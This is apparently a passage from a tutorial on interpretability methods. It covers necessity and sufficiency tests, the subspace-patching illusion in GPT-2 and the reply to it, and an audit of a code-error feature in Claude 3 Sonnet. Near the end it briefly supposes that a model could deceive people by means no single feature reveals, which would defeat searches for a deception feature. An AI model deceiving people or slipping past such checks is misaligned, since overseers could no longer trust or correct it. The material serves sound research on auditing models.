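Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often papers overstate their evidence. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. That count depends on how they classified common verbs. They treated "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim, while many researchers use it to mean only that the information can be decoded. They present the result as evidence that the terminology is unsettled, not that the findings are unreliable.

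### Necessity, sufficiency and use

A feature is sufficient for a behaviour if inserting its value into a run without the behaviour produces the behaviour. It is necessary if removing it from a run with the behaviour makes the behaviour disappear. As the earlier examples of redundancy show, a feature can be sufficient without being necessary. If two features both equal 1 in a run with the behaviour and 0 in a run without it, and either feature alone can produce the behaviour, then each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

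| Output | Insert $x_1=1$ where both were 0 | Remove $x_1$ where both were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | Output rises to 1, so $x_1$ is sufficient | Output stays at 1, so $x_1$ is not necessary |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ | Output stays at 0, so $x_1$ is not sufficient | Output falls to 0, so $x_1$ is necessary |

Someone who ran only the insertion test on the first network might call $x_1$ "the mechanism", although $x_2$ can do the same job. Joshi and colleagues single out this mistake and endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to run both tests.

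A separate question is whether the model uses a feature for a behaviour, meaning that in ordinary runs, later layers read the feature's value and this contributes to the behaviour. In the network with the maximum, the output depends on both features across ordinary inputs, even though neither is necessary when both equal 1. By contrast, setting the massive first-token activations to zero ruins the model's performance, but they hardly vary with the text, so the model cannot be using them to tell one text from another.

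Association is also a poor guide to whether a model uses a property. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Elazar and colleagues, who found that how well a classifier could read a property from a model's activations did not correlate with how much the property mattered for the task. Showing sufficiency through an intervention doesn't establish use either, because an edit can produce the right behaviour through a pathway that the model never uses without the edit.

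### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with subspace patching, which copies an activation from one run to another along only one or a few directions. Their smallest example is a network with one input, three hidden units and one output:

$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network copies its input to its output through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also varies with the input but is disconnected, so changing it does not affect the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is zero on every input.

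The hidden vector is (1, 0, 1) on an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) on an input of 5. Copying $h_3$ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

We can instead patch along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which has no $h_3$ component. The two hidden vectors have components $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patch adds $4/\sqrt{2}$ times the direction, which is $(2,2,0)$. The patched vector is $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\times2+1=5$.

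The output is the same as if the patch had changed the variable that the network uses. But the effect came through $h_2$, a dormant unit that no input activates. The disconnected unit differed between the two runs, and the dormant unit turned that difference into a change in the output. Patching either unit alone would have left the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John. To choose the right name, the model relies on information about which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries this information. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as intended when patched.

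They searched in the residual stream after layer 8 and inside that layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The table shows the percentage of the logit difference between the names that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
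|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(In the residual stream, "disconnected" means ignored by three attention heads that are known to read the position information.)

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Disconnected directions are plentiful in the MLP because it converts 3,072 numbers into 768 and so discards at least 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers replaced its weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. A successful patch is therefore not evidence that this MLP learned to carry the position of the names.

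The same mistake is possible with fact editing, in which researchers change one layer's weights so that the model outputs, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway. This would explain an earlier finding that edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

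Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that ordinary inputs usually make activations vary partly in directions that later weights ignore. A direction that the network really uses may therefore have a disconnected part, and failing the removal test would not make it illusory.

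They demonstrate this with $h_3$, which carries the signal in the toy network. Components at right angles to (0, 2, 1) have no effect on the output. Removing that component from the $h_3$ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

This result depends on a detail, however. The remaining vector has a length of about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 again. (Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the gap larger, but in this network it closes the gap.)

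Rescaling doesn't rescue the test, because it also restores the full effect of the illusory direction.

| Patch from input 5 into input 1 | Output, $h_3$ | Output, illusory direction |
|---|---|---|
| Full direction | 5 | 5 |
| Ignored part removed, not rescaled | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Ignored part removed, rescaled to length 1 | 5 | 5 |

The toy network has only one output, so the same direction remains after the removal whichever of the two directions we start from. The test therefore cannot distinguish them here, and without rescaling it even favours the illusory one. In GPT-2's MLP, up to 768 dimensions can remain, so the test can at least give different results for different directions. The contrast with the residual stream is better evidence than the toy example.

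Makelov and colleagues call the distinction in their toy example artificial, because rotating the hidden coordinates can make the illusory direction look like the real one. But they argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

Another objection is that the effect is small. The MLP patch changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing the answer. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and halving it lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, a considerable loss of confidence. Makelov and colleagues add that a few components with effects of this size could together change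 the answer.

Their experiments on factual recall are more open to criticism. They trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, the direction might just make the model give the other prompt's answer. The experiment on names does not have this problem, because they tested on new names and sentence templates.

The two groups mostly agree on the main result. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, patching the residual stream changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases, while patching the MLP did so in 4%. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions.

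Researchers still disagree about whether a pathway that opens only during an edit counts as part of how the network works. Makelov and colleagues also consider another interpretation, in which the MLP contains two meaningful directions whose effects cancel in every ordinary run, until a patch changes one without the other. They find this unlikely because it would require nearly exact cancellation in many layers. A dormant pathway may be useful for controlling the model, but it seems irrelevant to explaining why the model wrote "Mary" in an ordinary run, because it was inactive in that run.

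An SAE could in principle create a similar problem. If its encoder responded to a disconnected direction and its decoder wrote partly along a dormant one, swapping the feature's value between two prompts would have an effect that the model never produces. Training makes this less likely because the decoder has to reconstruct variation that occurs in real activations. SAEs on the residual stream have another advantage, because the stream carries everything the earlier layers computed at a given token. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions there for this reason.

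A researcher can also check directly by comparing later activations in the edited run with those in ordinary runs that show the same behaviour. In the toy network, $h_2$ would be 2 after the patch and 0 in every ordinary run.

### Auditing the code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they interpret as representing errors in code. It is active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not on typos in English. When they clamped it to 3 times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for code without a bug. When they clamped it to −5 times the maximum, the model produced output as if a real bug were not there.

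| Claim | Evidence for this feature | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It is active on bugs in code | Examples in three languages, and inactivity on English typos | Supported for the kinds of example shown |
| It is active on most bugs | No measured rate | Open |
| Strengthening it can produce an error message | Invented message at 3 times the maximum | Supported for the prompt tested |
| The model needs it to react to bugs | Ignored bug at −5 times the maximum, but no ablation to zero | Open |
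| Behaviour changes in proportion to its strength | Two extreme strengths | Open |
| Other features would not have the same effect | No random directions or equally active features for comparison | Open |

The feature is active in three programming languages, so it is unlikely to detect only a quirk of Python. Misspelling alone is not enough to activate it, as the English typos show. These examples were selected, however, and are evidence only of association. Templeton and colleagues report specificity curves for the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others, but not for this one.

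The invented error message is good evidence of sufficiency, because a random push of the same size might well have damaged the output but probably would not have produced a fitting error message. As with the bridge feature, however, steering this strong provides little evidence about the feature's effect at ordinary strengths.

Ablating the feature (setting it to zero) on many different bugs would show whether the model needs it. The negative clamp doesn't show this, because it pushes the feature far below zero. In multiples of the feature's maximum, if the feature is at 0.5 on a bug, ablation lowers it by 0.5, while clamping it to −5 lowers it by 5.5, which is 11 times as far. Whatever lies in the opposite direction may then cause the effect, as with other strongly negative clamps.

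The feature might represent an upcoming error message instead of a mistake in the code. Both labels apply to bugs that crash a program, and both are consistent with the two steering results. Testing the feature on programs to which only one label applies would distinguish between them.

| Program | Prediction if the feature means "bug" | Prediction if it means "error message coming" |
|---|---|---|
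| Returns a wrong average without crashing | Active | Inactive |
| Works correctly and raises an error on purpose | Inactive | Active |

Researchers could also strengthen the feature while the model answers a yes-or-no question such as "Is this code correct?" If the feature represents bugs, the model should answer "no" more often when the code is correct, even though an error message doesn't belong in the answer.

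*I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*, an outside commentary on the paper, points out some of these gaps. It calls the evidence for specificity highly suggestive but not conclusive, and recommends further tests and more than one example.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that the bug label may fit only the feature's largest activations, and that the feature may do something else at lower strengths. If so, ablating it would also harm abilities unrelated to bugs. Templeton and colleagues are less worried about weak activations, because the strongest ones affect behaviour most. *Comments* accepts that removing weak activations does less damage, but argues that they still matter.

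The notes suggest weighting specificity by activation strength as a compromise. In the earlier made-up example, the label fitted 48 of 50 strong activations and 95 of 950 weak ones. If each strong activation has strength 10 and each weak one has strength 1, weighting raises the label's specificity from about 14% to $(480+95)/(500+950)$, or about 40%. The label still doesn't fit most of the total activation. To find out whether the rest matters, a researcher could remove the code-error feature only where it is weakly active and measure how much the model's predictions worsen on correct code.

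### How much of a model features can explain

Even if the code-error feature passed every test, we would not know how much of the model consists of features like it. The strong feature hypothesis is that a network represents every variable it uses as a direction, and that people can understand each direction's meaning on its own. If this is true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model. Few researchers defend the hypothesis outright, but a plan to list all of a model's features and check each for danger depends on something close to it.

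There are good reasons to doubt that labelling features fully explains a model's computation. A model can follow a rule without having a feature for it. It might always put English adjectives before nouns because of many small tendencies in its weights, none of which represents the rule. Some variables may make sense only as steps in a computation, such as a record of how far a search has got, and reading the texts that activate them would not reveal this. A label also leaves the earlier computation unexplained. If the code-error feature does represent bugs, something in the preceding layers must have detected them.

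A larger catalogue of features is not always a better explanation. A model that represents the seven days of the week separately from the two halves of the day needs nine features. A large SAE might instead learn all 14 combinations, such as "Tuesday morning", and hide the simpler structure.

These objections don't undermine claims about individual features, because some concepts can correspond to directions even if much of the model works differently. The evidence for the bridge feature, for example, does not depend on a complete catalogue of features. But the objections do weaken conclusions drawn from a feature's absence. If researchers search a dictionary for a deception feature and find none, the model could still deceive people by means that no single feature represents.

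Methods that search for causal variables directly also have weaknesses. DAS requires a researcher to propose a variable in advance and construct pairs of prompts that differ in it. Its search is also powerful enough to find effective directions in an MLP with random weights. SAEs don't require a variable to be proposed in advance, but many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, as Joshi and colleagues note, so a good reconstruction does not show that the features are the model's own. Researchers who switch from one approach to the other still need controls and new test examples.

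Researchers also disagree about how much the field should rely on metrics at this stage. In 2024 Chris Olah warned against rigorously measuring ill-founded metrics, and SAEs trained on random networks get high interpretability scores, which shows that the danger is real. Without shared tests, however, methods are hard to compare, and a popular one can escape scrutiny for a long time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask that explanations be falsifiable and faithful to what happens inside the model. A researcher can make an explanation falsifiable without a general metric, for example by predicting in advance that a silent bug will activate the code-error feature and a deliberate exception will not.

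A more pragmatic school, which Joshi and colleagues associate with Neel Nanda and others, would judge interpretability by its success on measurable tasks chosen to serve a larger goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers built on SAE features that stopped working when the data changed.

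How strong the causal evidence needs to be depends on how the feature will be used. A software team that wants to flag suspicious code for human review can measure how many known bugs the code-error feature catches in its own programs. An association between the feature and bugs is enough for this use, as long as the team tests it again when it starts using another programming language. If the team wants to switch the feature off to stop false alarms, it needs to know what else the model uses the feature for.
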